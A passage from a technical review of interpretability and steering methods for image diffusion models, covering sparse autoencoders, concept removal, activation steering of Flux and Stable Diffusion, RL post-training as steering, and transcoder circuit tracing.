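Researchers must first choose a block, because a U-Net's activations differ in size and scale between blocks. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. They switched off each of its 11 cross-attention transformer blocks in turn and chose the four that affected the images most. They trained an SAE on each chosen block's update (its output minus its input), so that the features describe what the block contributes.

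Most studies treat every position in a block's grid as a separate training example and use one SAE for all positions. With a 16 × 16 grid, Surkov and colleagues got 384 million examples from 1.5 million prompts. A feature's strengths across the grid form a map of where it is active. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) instead averaged the activations over all positions, which describes the image as a whole but discards location.

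Studies differ more in which denoising steps they train SAEs on. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one SAE on activations from all 50 steps.

| Study | Main model | Positions | Denoising steps | Guidance pass |
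|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | Separate | One-step generation | No guidance |
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Averaged | One SAE per noise level | Empty prompt |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Separate | One SAE per step, for three steps | One SAE per pass |
| Cywiński and Deja | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Separate | One SAE for all 50 steps | Prompted pass |

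Classifier-free guidance affects editing as well as training, because it multiplies an edit to the prompted pass alone by the guidance strength s but doesn't amplify an edit to both passes. Adding a feature to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted one raises the factor to 2s − 1. At s = 5, the factor is 1 for editing both passes equally, 5 for editing the prompted pass alone, and 9 for adding and subtracting. This would explain why Surkov and colleagues saw no visible effect in SDXL when they added a tiger-texture feature to both passes, even at double strength. The other two methods worked, and adding and subtracting worked best.

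### What the blocks of SDXL Turbo contribute

The four blocks have different roles:

- **down.2.1**, in the shrinking half of the U-Net, affects composition. Switching it off changed the size, orientation and framing of objects.
- **mid.0**, at the bottleneck, has features that are active on, for example, the left side of faces or people in the background. Editing them has only subtle effects.
- **up.0.0**, in the expanding half, adds local details such as collars and buttons.
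- **up.0.1** adds colour, texture and style.

The bottleneck's weak effect is surprising given the success of h-space editing. But Kwon and colleagues mostly edited smaller models trained on one kind of picture, while Surkov and colleagues edited one block's update in a large text-conditioned model.

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to measure the features' effects. It generates two pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, and a segmentation model outlines both animals. The method ranks features by how much more active they are in the pig than in the bunny. It then generates the bunny again while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features. A good edit moves the picture towards the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, with little overall change, as measured by LPIPS.

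SAE features did better than single neurons in eight of nine categories of edit. They also beat a steering baseline that transferred the block's whole update. The exception was object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The steering baseline was still highly effective, and the SAE edits came closer to it as the researchers transferred more features. The SAE's main advantage is therefore that it can transfer part of the difference between two pictures. The researchers checked the first 50 examples in each category by hand and kept the 20 to 47 in which the pictures and outlines were right, so the results come from favourable cases.

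The benchmark rarely selected features from down.2.1, although they had strong effects when the researchers edited pictures by hand. This may be because two pictures with the same noise and similar prompts already share a composition, which leaves little for that block to transfer.

The SAEs also worked on four-step SDXL Turbo and on ordinary SDXL with 20 or more steps, without further training. Concept sliders also transferred between SDXL and its distilled versions without retraining.

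### Which layers hold which details?

Kim and colleagues gave real photographs to several diffusion models with an empty prompt and trained separate SAEs for each dataset, layer and noise level. On pet photographs, features from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 grouped animals by their position in the frame. Features from the second stage of the network's expanding half picked out breeds such as the Samoyed, and those from a later stage responded to textures such as grass.

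The paper measures a feature's purity mainly by the standard deviation of the class labels of its ten most activating images. This score depends on how the pet dataset's 37 breeds are numbered. If they are numbered from 1 to 37, an even split between breeds 1 and 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, while an even split between breeds 1 and 37 gives 18. Ten random images would give about 10. The best layer scored 8.59 and the bottleneck 9.48, so by this measure the average feature was only slightly purer than chance, and the layers differed little.

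Classification gives clearer evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to identify the breed from each layer's activations. The table shows its accuracy at two of the 1,000 noise levels. DeepFloyd-IF is a U-Net that works directly on pixels, and DiT is a diffusion transformer.

| Model and layer | Accuracy at t = 25 | Accuracy at t = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
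| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second expanding stage | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, second expanding stage | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, second expanding stage | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| DiT, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

All three U-Nets had more information about breeds after the bottleneck than in it. The gap was much smaller on Caltech-101, where the classes are as different as elephants and sailing ships, and coarse shape is often enough to tell them apart. The classifier used the original activations, not the SAE features, so the results show that a layer contains the information, but not that the SAE has separated it into meaningful features.

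### Layout first, style later

Tinaz and colleagues used SAE features to predict where each object named in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. For each noun, they marked the positions where the active features had similar labels. At the first denoising step, when the model's estimate of the clean image shows nothing recognisable, predictions from bottleneck features had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the final objects. For two regions of 100 pixels each, that is an overlap of about 41 pixels. Accuracy rose until the middle of generation and then levelled off.

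They next tried to control the layout by adding the features of an object, such as a dog, in one quarter of the picture and subtracting them elsewhere. Across ten objects, the object ended up in the chosen quarter 80% of the time with early edits, 35% with middle edits and 23% with late edits, compared with 25% by chance.

The early edits were also ten times as strong as the middle ones, so the fall from 80% to 35% is not purely an effect of timing. Stronger middle edits might not have helped, though, because the ones used already distorted the pictures. The early edits may have needed to be that strong because the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted pass both carry information around the edited block.

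Style edits worked best in the middle of the denoising process. Tinaz and colleagues added features for a cartoon look, sea and sand, and paintings, using 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels by any amount.

| When the edit ran | Success | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
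| Middle | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The success rates alone are misleading, because late edits counted as successful 78% of the time but changed only minor textures. The middle steps stand out more clearly in the average rise in similarity. Early edits changed the composition without producing the style.

### Labelling and checking features

The features an SAE learns are numbered but have no descriptive labels. To label each feature, Surkov and colleagues showed GPT-4o images in which the feature was inactive, weak or strong, and asked for a short description. The labels for the down.2.1 block included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Labels for the other three blocks were not good enough to use.

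They then checked the down.2.1 features in three ways:

- **Do pictures with the same active feature have something in common?** Their average CLIP similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random pictures and 0.65 for pictures that activate the same neuron.
- **Does the feature produce what its label describes?** The researchers activated each feature with an empty prompt. The resulting pictures had an average similarity of 0.19 to the label, close to the 0.21 for pictures that naturally activate the feature. Random pictures scored 0.12.
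- **Is the feature active whenever it should be?** Among pictures generated from the prompts closest to its label, the average feature was active somewhere in 60%, compared with 6% for random prompts.

So an inactive feature is weak evidence that its concept is absent. Some of the missing 40% may come from poor labels or pictures that did not follow their prompts.

Tinaz and colleagues named features without using a language model. They ran an object detector and a segmentation model on 40,000 generated pictures, and gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active and the object's region had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. This method scales well, but it can only name things that the detector can outline. The researchers chose the three style features partly by looking at the pictures that activated them most.

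Some features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these are artefacts of requiring the SAE to use a fixed number of features. But some may represent real information about position, because Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes on SDXL Turbo's activations that identified a patch's position with at least 95% accuracy.

The evidence depends on selected examples to varying degrees. Surkov and colleagues show hand-picked features, but also the first and last few features in each SAE, which amount to a random sample. For Flux, their only evidence is example pictures.

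### Using features to remove concepts

Cywiński and Deja used SAE features to stop a model from generating chosen objects and styles. For a concept c, they gave feature i a score at every timestep t:

score(i, t) = μ_i(t, c) / Σ_j μ_j(t, c) − μ_i(t, not c) / Σ_j μ_j(t, not c)

Here μ_i(t, c) is the feature's average strength in pictures of the concept. A feature that accounts for 5% of all feature activity in dog pictures and 1% in other pictures scores 0.04 for dogs. During generation, the method multiplies the strength of the highest-scoring features by a negative number whenever they are unusually active. The method needed one feature per timestep for a style and about two for an object.

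The method was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks whether the target concept is gone and whether the other concepts remain. ESD and SalUn are earlier methods that fine-tune the model.

| Measure | SAeUron | SalUn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target style removed | 95.8% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
| Other styles kept | 99.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Objects kept when removing a style | 99.4% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
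| Target object removed | 78.8% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| Other objects kept | 95.5% | 96.4% | 55.8% |
| Styles kept when removing an object | 95.6% | 99.6% | 44.2% |
| Average | 94.0% | 92.4% | 77.6% |

SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods compared, mainly because it removed styles with little damage to anything else. When it removed 49 of the 50 styles at once, the remaining style stayed recognisable in 96.7% of pictures. It was less reliable for objects, and the researchers had to tune the number of features and the multiplier separately for them. On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, it reduced detections of exposed body parts from 743 to 18.

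These results depend on the SAE's training data, which included every style and object in the benchmark. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half the styles, it removed 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the others. The method also doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE can generate the concept again.

Later methods use labels during training to make features match concepts. *SAEmnesia* assigns each concept to a single feature and improves on the earlier SAE method by 9.22% for UnlearnCanvas objects. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of active features. *CASL* first trains an ordinary SAE, then learns a linear mapping from its features to human-defined concepts. Supervision makes features easier to use, but it also makes them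 weaker evidence that the model itself separates those concepts.

### Does a feature keep its meaning from step to step?

Surkov and colleagues found that neighbouring denoising steps activate very similar sets of features, but distant steps may still differ. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.985 between neighbours is an angle of about 10 degrees, and nine such changes in the same direction would leave the first and last sets with no features in common. A feature's effect can also change while the feature stays active. In their SDXL examples, features from the style block began to take effect later in generation than those from the composition block.

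Tinaz and colleagues used a separate SAE for each step, so feature 1722 at the first step has no built-in connection to feature 1722 at the middle step. They matched features across steps by the similarity of their labels, so a labelling error can look like a change in meaning.

An SAE trained on all timesteps gives each feature a fixed direction, but it can still use different features for the same concept at different timesteps. Cywiński and Deja found that their features tended to be active either in the early timesteps or in the middle and late ones. Their method scores features separately at each timestep, so it can switch from one dog feature to another during generation.

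In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one SAE on four SDXL blocks and all 50 denoising steps, with the timestep as an extra input. They then selected the ten features most specific to each of eight concepts. When they selected from a different range of steps, the average overlap was equivalent to about 8.5 of the ten features. With a different random seed, it was only about 7, compared with 8.5 for separate SAEs on one-step SDXL Turbo. The features active for a concept therefore depend on the seed, even when the set of features is fixed. Activity related to a concept also moved from down.2.1 to later blocks as denoising proceeded.

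### Following a feature through time

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, treated the activations at one position over several steps as a single object, a trajectory. They used six of the 50 steps at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5. An SAE trained directly on these trajectories spends much of its capacity on information that persists from one step to the next. Their method, ReSAE, first removes what a linear model can predict from the previous step:

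r_i = a_i − (W_i·a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the normalised activation at step i, and W_i and b_i come from a regression over the training images. The SAE learns from the first activation and the five residuals, [a_0, r_1, …, r_5].

Suppose something new appears in the image at the second of four steps, and each later activation is 0.9 times the one before. The activations are 0, 10, 9 and 8.1, and the residuals are 0, 10, 0 and 0. An SAE trained on the activations needs a feature that covers three steps, while ReSAE needs one that covers only the second. Running the linear model forward from that feature recovers 0, 10, 9 and 8.1. Each ReSAE feature therefore has a direction at every step and a record of when it first appears.

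To test the timing, Yeung and colleagues took 290 pairs of prompts, such as a cat and a tiger, and switched from one prompt to the other at one of four steps. A linear classifier then had to identify the step from the change in the features, with a chance accuracy of 25%.

| SAE design | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, residuals |
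|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| One SAE on pooled steps | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |
| One SAE on raw trajectories | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate SAEs on each step's residuals | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |

ReSAE was better than the SAE trained on pooled steps at detecting when the change occurred, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Separate SAEs for each step did best when all features were used, partly because each feature belongs to a single step, so the active features reveal the time. However, separate SAEs cannot follow a feature from one step to another. ReSAE also worked on a diffusion transformer. Using five features, it identified the change in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE, which takes the timestep as an input.

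By Yeung and colleagues' measure, 64% of ReSAE features act mainly at one transition between steps, compared with 4% for the SAE trained on raw trajectories. The measure uses the same linear model as ReSAE's training, which favours ReSAE. When it uses simple differences between neighbouring steps instead, the figures are 59% and 37%.

In ReSAE, one feature covers the whole trajectory, so features don't have to be matched across steps. But a feature may not mean the same thing throughout, because its direction can change at every step. In steering tests, most differences between the designs were within the margin of error. The features indicate when a change happened better than they indicate what changed, and five of them were not enough to identify the kind of edit.

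## Do residual-stream tools work on diffusion transformers such as Flux?

Activation steering works on diffusion transformers much as it does on language models. Researchers can take the difference between activations for contrasting prompts and add it to a block's output. Sparse autoencoders also work, but on Flux they needed an extra normalisation step, and there is less evidence that their features control the picture. The logit lens works least well, because a diffusion transformer predicts noise or velocity instead of word scores.

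### A residual stream that depends on the timestep

In a diffusion transformer, adaLN-Zero rescales what each layer reads from the residual stream and what it adds back. The equations below simplify those in *TSGate* (2026), with x for the stream and F for the layer:

x̂ = (1 + γ(t)) ⊙ LN(x) + β(t)

x_new = x + α(t) ⊙ F(x̂)

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's activations to a standard size, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In a typical language model, the scale and shift are constant after training, and there is no gate α. Here all three change with the timestep. Peebles and Xie set the gate to zero at the start of training, so each block initially passes its input through unchanged.

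A steering vector added to the stream stays in the sum, and the gates do not rescale it, but later layers respond to it more strongly at some timesteps than at others. Suppose the vector raises one entry of LN(x) by 0.2. If 1 + γ is 2 at one step and 0.5 at another, the layer's input rises by 0.4 at the first and 0.1 at the second. Layer normalisation also divides by the size of the stream, so the same vector has less effect when the stream is larger. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that this size varied about tenfold between timesteps in Flux.

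### What a logit lens would show

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that the logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if the remaining layers would add nothing to it. In a diffusion transformer, the lens would produce a patch of noise or velocity for each image token.

Converting that into a picture creates a problem that language models do not have. In Flux, the noisy image is x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε and the velocity is v = ε − x_0, so the clean estimate is

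x̂_0 = x_t − t·v

An error of 0.5 in the velocity shifts the estimate by 0.45 at t = 0.9, but by only 0.05 at t = 0.1. Late in generation, the lens would show something close to the finished picture at almost any depth, because x_t already contains it. The text tokens have no output layer, so the lens would not work on them. Barez and colleagues note that even in language models, the lens gives only correlational evidence.

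### Dictionary learning on Flux

Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the image tokens of Flux.1 Schnell, a distilled version of Flux that can generate a picture in one step. Most of their experiments used the last double-stream block, about halfway through the model's parameters. The first SAEs explained over 60% of the variance in the activations, but more than 99% of their features were dead, meaning they almost never activated.

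The cause was that most of the variance lay along a few dozen directions, which is unusually uneven compared with text models. Suppose activations vary by about 10 along one direction and about 1 along another. A 20% error in reconstructing the first adds 2² = 4 to the squared error, while ignoring the second completely adds only 1, so training mostly reduces error along the first. The researchers used PCA to find these directions and divided the activations along each one by their standard deviation. In the example, the two errors then become 0.04 and 1. Fewer than 30% of the features were dead after this change. Dividing by the standard deviation without PCA worked about as well.

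They also tested inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from real activations instead of learning one by gradient descent. ITDA reconstructs each new activation as a sparse sum of existing entries, and adds the activation to the dictionary if the error exceeds a threshold. Building the dictionary takes minutes instead of hours, and researchers can trace every entry back to a patch of a particular image. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

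To compare the interpretability of SAE features, ITDA features and single MLP neurons, Shabalin and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the images that activated each one most, with the active areas in blue, and asked it to describe what the images had in common. Gemini then scored how well the description fitted individual images. SAE and ITDA features scored about the same, and both did better than neurons, although a few neurons scored very highly. Because the blue areas were visible during scoring, the test measures whether a description fits but not whether it predicts where the feature will be active. The researchers also noticed by eye that ITDA entries mostly matched colours, textures and regions, while SAE features matched objects such as hats and faces, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

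Steering with SAE features had more limited success. The researchers added a feature's direction to part of the image for only the first five of seven steps, because steering at every step left visible artefacts. An anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. The researchers gave examples but no success rate.

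Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related. The training data may also be part of the reason. They trained the SAEs only on single-step generations, which start from pure noise, so most of the steps they steered were unlike the training data.

### Giving the autoencoder the timestep

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, built an SAE for activations from many timesteps. They trained one for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-Alpha, the diffusion transformer that reads its prompt through cross-attention. Before encoding an activation x, TIDE computes

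x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

where the scale and shift depend on the timestep and start from the values in the model's own adaLN layers. Huang and colleagues also tried training on a random sixteenth of the tokens in each image. The table gives the results on validation data.

| Method | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain SAE, sampled tokens | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
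| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled tokens | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Conditioning on the timestep cut the error by 17% to 19%, but sampling tokens improved cosine similarity more than conditioning did. The timestep helps, though a plain SAE already handles the changing activations fairly well. Both designs had an easier task than the Flux SAEs because they could use 5% of their features at once, compared with 0.1% (64 of about 64,000) in Shabalin and colleagues' interpretability test.

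TIDE features responded to things such as shadows, distant objects and the beaks of eagles. Editing these features could remove Rococo decoration from a building or make a boy look older. However, Huang and colleagues give only example pictures of these edits and concede that specialised editing methods produce better results.

### One steering method for text and images

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tested the same steering method on both kinds of model. A standard steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, which can push some of them outside the range that the model normally produces. Their method, Linear-AcT, also adjusts the spread. For each activation, it sorts the values from the source prompts and from the target prompts, pairs them in order, and fits a line:

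T(a) = ω·a + β

If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 4, 6 and 8, the fit gives T(a) = 2a + 2, which reproduces the targets exactly. Adding the difference of the means, 4, would give 5, 6 and 7. A strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the old and new values:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

The method fits the layers in order, with the earlier edits already in place, so that it does not correct the same difference twice.

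Linear-AcT reduced toxic continuations 7.5-fold in the language model Gemma2-2B and 4.3-fold in Llama3-8B. Shifting only the mean reduced them 7.7-fold and 4.2-fold, so also adjusting the spread made little difference in these models.

The image experiments used a distilled SDXL, which has a U-Net, and Flux Schnell. The source prompts were 2,048 ordinary captions, and the target prompts were the same captions with words added for a style such as anime or watercolour. At full strength, the share of SDXL images that a CLIP classifier assigned to the style rose from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Full strength worked best on both image models and in the language tests. ITI, a competing method developed for language models, could also control style, but its best strength was 2 on SDXL and 1 on Flux.

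Image models often draw objects that a prompt mentions only to exclude, such as the elephant in a caption ending "a pink elephant is missing". Linear-AcT also removed these objects more effectively than ITI and changed less of the rest of the picture.

The image version of the procedure averages activations over image positions instead of text tokens, and is otherwise the same. However, another language-model method, AURA, which dampens the neurons that respond to unwanted content, reduced toxicity in text but produced noisy images.

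### SHIFT: steering through the text stream

Flux has more places to steer than a language model because its first 19 blocks keep separate text and image streams. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steered the text stream to stop Flux from drawing unwanted content. They collected pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity", and averaged the difference in activations separately for each token position and block. They used 135 pairs for nudity and 20 for an object or style.

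They added these vectors to the text stream after each block, not to the update that the block computes, because correcting only the update leaves in place any difference that was already in the stream when it entered the block. For example, suppose one entry of the text stream is 5 when it enters a block with the source prompt and 2 with the target prompt, and the block adds 2 and 1 respectively. The output should change from 7 to 3. Correcting only the update gives 5 + 1 = 6, while correcting the output gives 3. In tests, steering the attention output suppressed nudity about as well but damaged image quality more.

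SHIFT also steers the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt. Flux combines it with the timestep to compute the adaLN scales, shifts and gates, so a prompt can affect the image through this vector as well as through its tokens. SHIFT sets the strength of the edit inside the transformer by comparing the prompt with the concept and by using a linear classifier to detect the concept in the current activations.

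Konovalova and colleagues generated images from the same 4,703 risky prompts as Cywiński and Deja, and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector.

| Model | No steering | SHIFT | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 612 | 105 | 342 |
| Flux dev | 605 | 152 | 173 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 267 | 29 | – |

SHIFT's advantage was large on Schnell but small on Flux dev, the version that needs more steps. The best competitor on Flux dev was UCE, which edits the weights with a formula. Several competing methods were developed for older models and had no recommended settings for Flux, which may have put them at a disadvantage. On ordinary captions, SHIFT barely changed Schnell's image quality.

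The method also works on prompts that do not name the concept. Only 1.5% of the prompts referred to nudity explicitly, and on Flux dev, nudity detections for the remaining prompts fell from 544 to 146. A vector for Snoopy also worked on prompts for "Charlie Brown's dog". The researchers did not test prompts optimised to evade the steering.

Steering with these vectors is imprecise. At the highest strength, it reduced the share of images in which people saw unwanted glasses from 93% to 52%, and it changed the rest of the picture considerably. The vectors also don't separate harmful concepts cleanly. Those for six categories, including violence and self-harm, had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, though some of that similarity may arise because the researchers built all six from the same base prompts.

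SHIFT computes its vectors at the first denoising step and reuses them at every later one. In the Snoopy test on Schnell, this worked as well as using separate vectors for each step, even though Konovalova and colleagues measured the directions drifting apart, most of all in the last two of the four steps. Steering only the first two steps lowered the images' similarity to Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.8, close to the 18.7 reached by steering all four. Steering only the last two lowered it to 26.5. Konovalova and colleagues take the success of the reused vectors as a sign that the representation is stable over time. A simpler explanation is that an outdated vector does little harm at steps where the text stream has little influence.

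### Does reinforcement learning act like a steering vector?

Developers often improve an image model with reinforcement learning (RL) after its main training. The model generates pictures, a reward function scores them, and training changes the weights to raise the score. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the improvement a fixed set of steering vectors could reproduce.

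The main model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The method left its weights unchanged and added one vector of 1,536 numbers to each of 47 block outputs, 24 in the image stream and 23 in the text stream. It used separate vectors for the prompted and unprompted guidance passes, and for the first and second halves of the 40 denoising steps. That makes 47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768 parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with RL. The same vectors were used for every prompt, token and random seed.

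The researchers fitted the vectors s so that the steered model's velocity matched that of the RL-tuned model:

L(s) = E‖v_steered(x_t, t) − v_RL(x_t, t)‖²

The fit did not use the reward. The table shows how much of the RL-tuned model's reward gain the fitted vectors recovered, compared with the usual approach from language models, which takes the average difference between the two models' activations. For example, RL raised the text-rendering score by 0.344, and the fitted vectors raised it by 0.325, or 94.4% as much.

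| Model | Reward | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore (human preference) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, no penalty for drifting from the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Rendering the requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval (objects, counts, colours, positions) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
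| Flux dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Flux dev | HPSv2.1 (human preference) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | HPSv3 (human preference) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

Steering by adding a constant vector therefore carries over from language models, but averaging does not always find a vector that works. For text rendering, almost all of the useful change lay outside the average direction. When Meral and colleagues instead trained the vectors directly with RL, starting from zero, they got 104.6% of the RL-tuned models' gain on text rendering and 103.6% on PickScore. In a study, 25 raters liked the steered images about as much as those from the RL-tuned models.

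One set of vectors for all steps did nearly as well as separate sets for the two step bins. Most of the gain came from the early steps, as in SHIFT. Vectors applied only to the text stream in the prompted pass during the early steps (35,328 parameters in all) recovered 89.5% of the gain for text rendering and 73.7% for PickScore.

### How one vector helps with different prompts

The same vector can help one picture spell a shop sign and another spell a book title because joint attention turns it into a different change for each image patch. Suppose a patch gives a share m of its attention to text tokens, and steering adds a vector δ to every text key. The new share m′ satisfies

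m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ/√d)

where q is the patch's query and d is its length. If m is 0.27 and the exponent is 0.7, the share rises to about 0.43. For a patch whose query gives −0.7, it falls to about 0.16. In cross-attention, where patches attend only to text, the same shift would cancel out. In the real model, normalisation makes the shift differ between tokens, so the formula is a simplification.

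Meral and colleagues tested this route by making image tokens attend to the text keys and values from the unsteered model. The steering vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in text rendering and 10.5% of their gain in PickScore. The RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of theirs. This is good causal evidence that steering and RL both work largely by changing the information that image tokens get from the text tokens.

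### Where the claim stops

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, which shows that constant vectors are enough to reproduce most of the gain in reward. Meral and colleagues do not claim that the RL-tuned models need such vectors, or that the weight changes from RL are low-rank. The steered models also differ from the RL-tuned ones. The vectors closed 88% of the squared difference in velocity for PickScore, but only 69% for text rendering.

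To test whether steering vectors can imitate any small change to the weights, the researchers also fitted vectors to models with random weight changes of a similar size. These vectors reduced the mismatch by 44% and 33%, compared with 87% and 69% for the corresponding RL-tuned models, so the vectors imitated the changes from RL better than they imitated the random ones.

The individual vectors are harder to interpret. Two fits for text rendering achieved nearly the same gain, although their vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33, so there is no single "spelling direction", and a vector that works is not necessarily the one that RL found.

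All eight RL-tuned models were trained with policy-gradient methods, so the result may not hold for other ways of training on preferences. The result was weaker for DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a new subject. For six fictional people that Flux had never seen, steering vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. The vectors could roughly reproduce a person's general look, but often got the face wrong.

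## Can circuits be traced through an image diffusion transformer?

A circuit is a set of features inside a network and the connections through which they produce a result. Researchers have traced circuits through part of Flux with a method called DifFRACT, published in June 2026. Its graphs show how a prompt's influence passes from feature to feature, and some have led to edits that worked better than editing a single feature. But a graph for an image feature explains only about half of that feature's input, and the graphs cover 16 of Flux's 57 blocks.

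### Scoring components one at a time

Earlier researchers looked for the parts of a model that matter for a concept, without mapping how those parts connect. Causal tracing, a technique from language models, corrupts the prompt, restores one layer's original activations, and checks whether the picture recovers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) found layers with this effect throughout Stable Diffusion's U-Net, but only one in its text encoder. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that this single text-encoder layer exists only when CLIP is the sole text encoder, and that only 5% of SDXL's layers had a causal effect. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) locates concepts in specific blocks of diffusion transformers and fine-tunes only those blocks.

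Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored individual weights. Their score for weight w_i is

w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

where J measures how much naming the concept in the prompt changes the predicted noise. The score estimates how far J would fall if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.2 with a slope of 3 scores 0.6, so removing it should weaken the concept. A weight of −0.1 with a slope of 4 scores −0.4, so removing it should strengthen the concept.

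For each of ten objects, the researchers set the top 0.1% of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4's MLP layers to zero. A classifier then recognised the erased object in an average of 1.8% of images and the other objects in 71.2%, both down from 78.2%. Removing weights with negative scores, calculated from the training loss, raised the success rate for "cassette player" from 7.2% to 27.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge is localised, which seems to contradict the causal tracing results. However, a concept can depend on few weights and still involve many layers. Their method spreads the removed weights across the network because it caps the share it removes from each row of each layer.

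In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) scored SAE features instead of weights. Their method, DiffLens, trains a small classifier to predict an attribute such as gender from the U-Net's bottleneck. It then raises each feature from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effect on the classifier's prediction. On a face model with a gender bias score of 0.226, equivalent to a 66:34 split, editing the highest-scoring features reduced the bias score to 0.002. Editing the most active features instead raised it to 0.303, so strong activity is a poor guide to which features to edit.

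### Transcoders for Flux

A score for each feature doesn't show how one feature affects the next. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't solve this, because they only reconstruct the activation at one point. Between two SAE features there may be an MLP layer with thousands of neurons, each applying its own nonlinear function.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) addressed this in language models with the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Some later studies use cross-layer transcoders, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes as predicting contributions to all later MLP outputs together. Mazur and colleagues, who developed DifFRACT, used the simpler single-layer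 kind.

They trained 32 transcoders on Flux Schnell, one for each stream in the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and uses the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE. As in TIDE, each transcoder first scales and shifts its input by amounts that depend on the timestep. The loss divides the squared error by the variance of the MLP's output and adds a penalty on the feature strengths. The division makes errors comparable across layers, streams and steps, between which the typical output size varies 13-fold.

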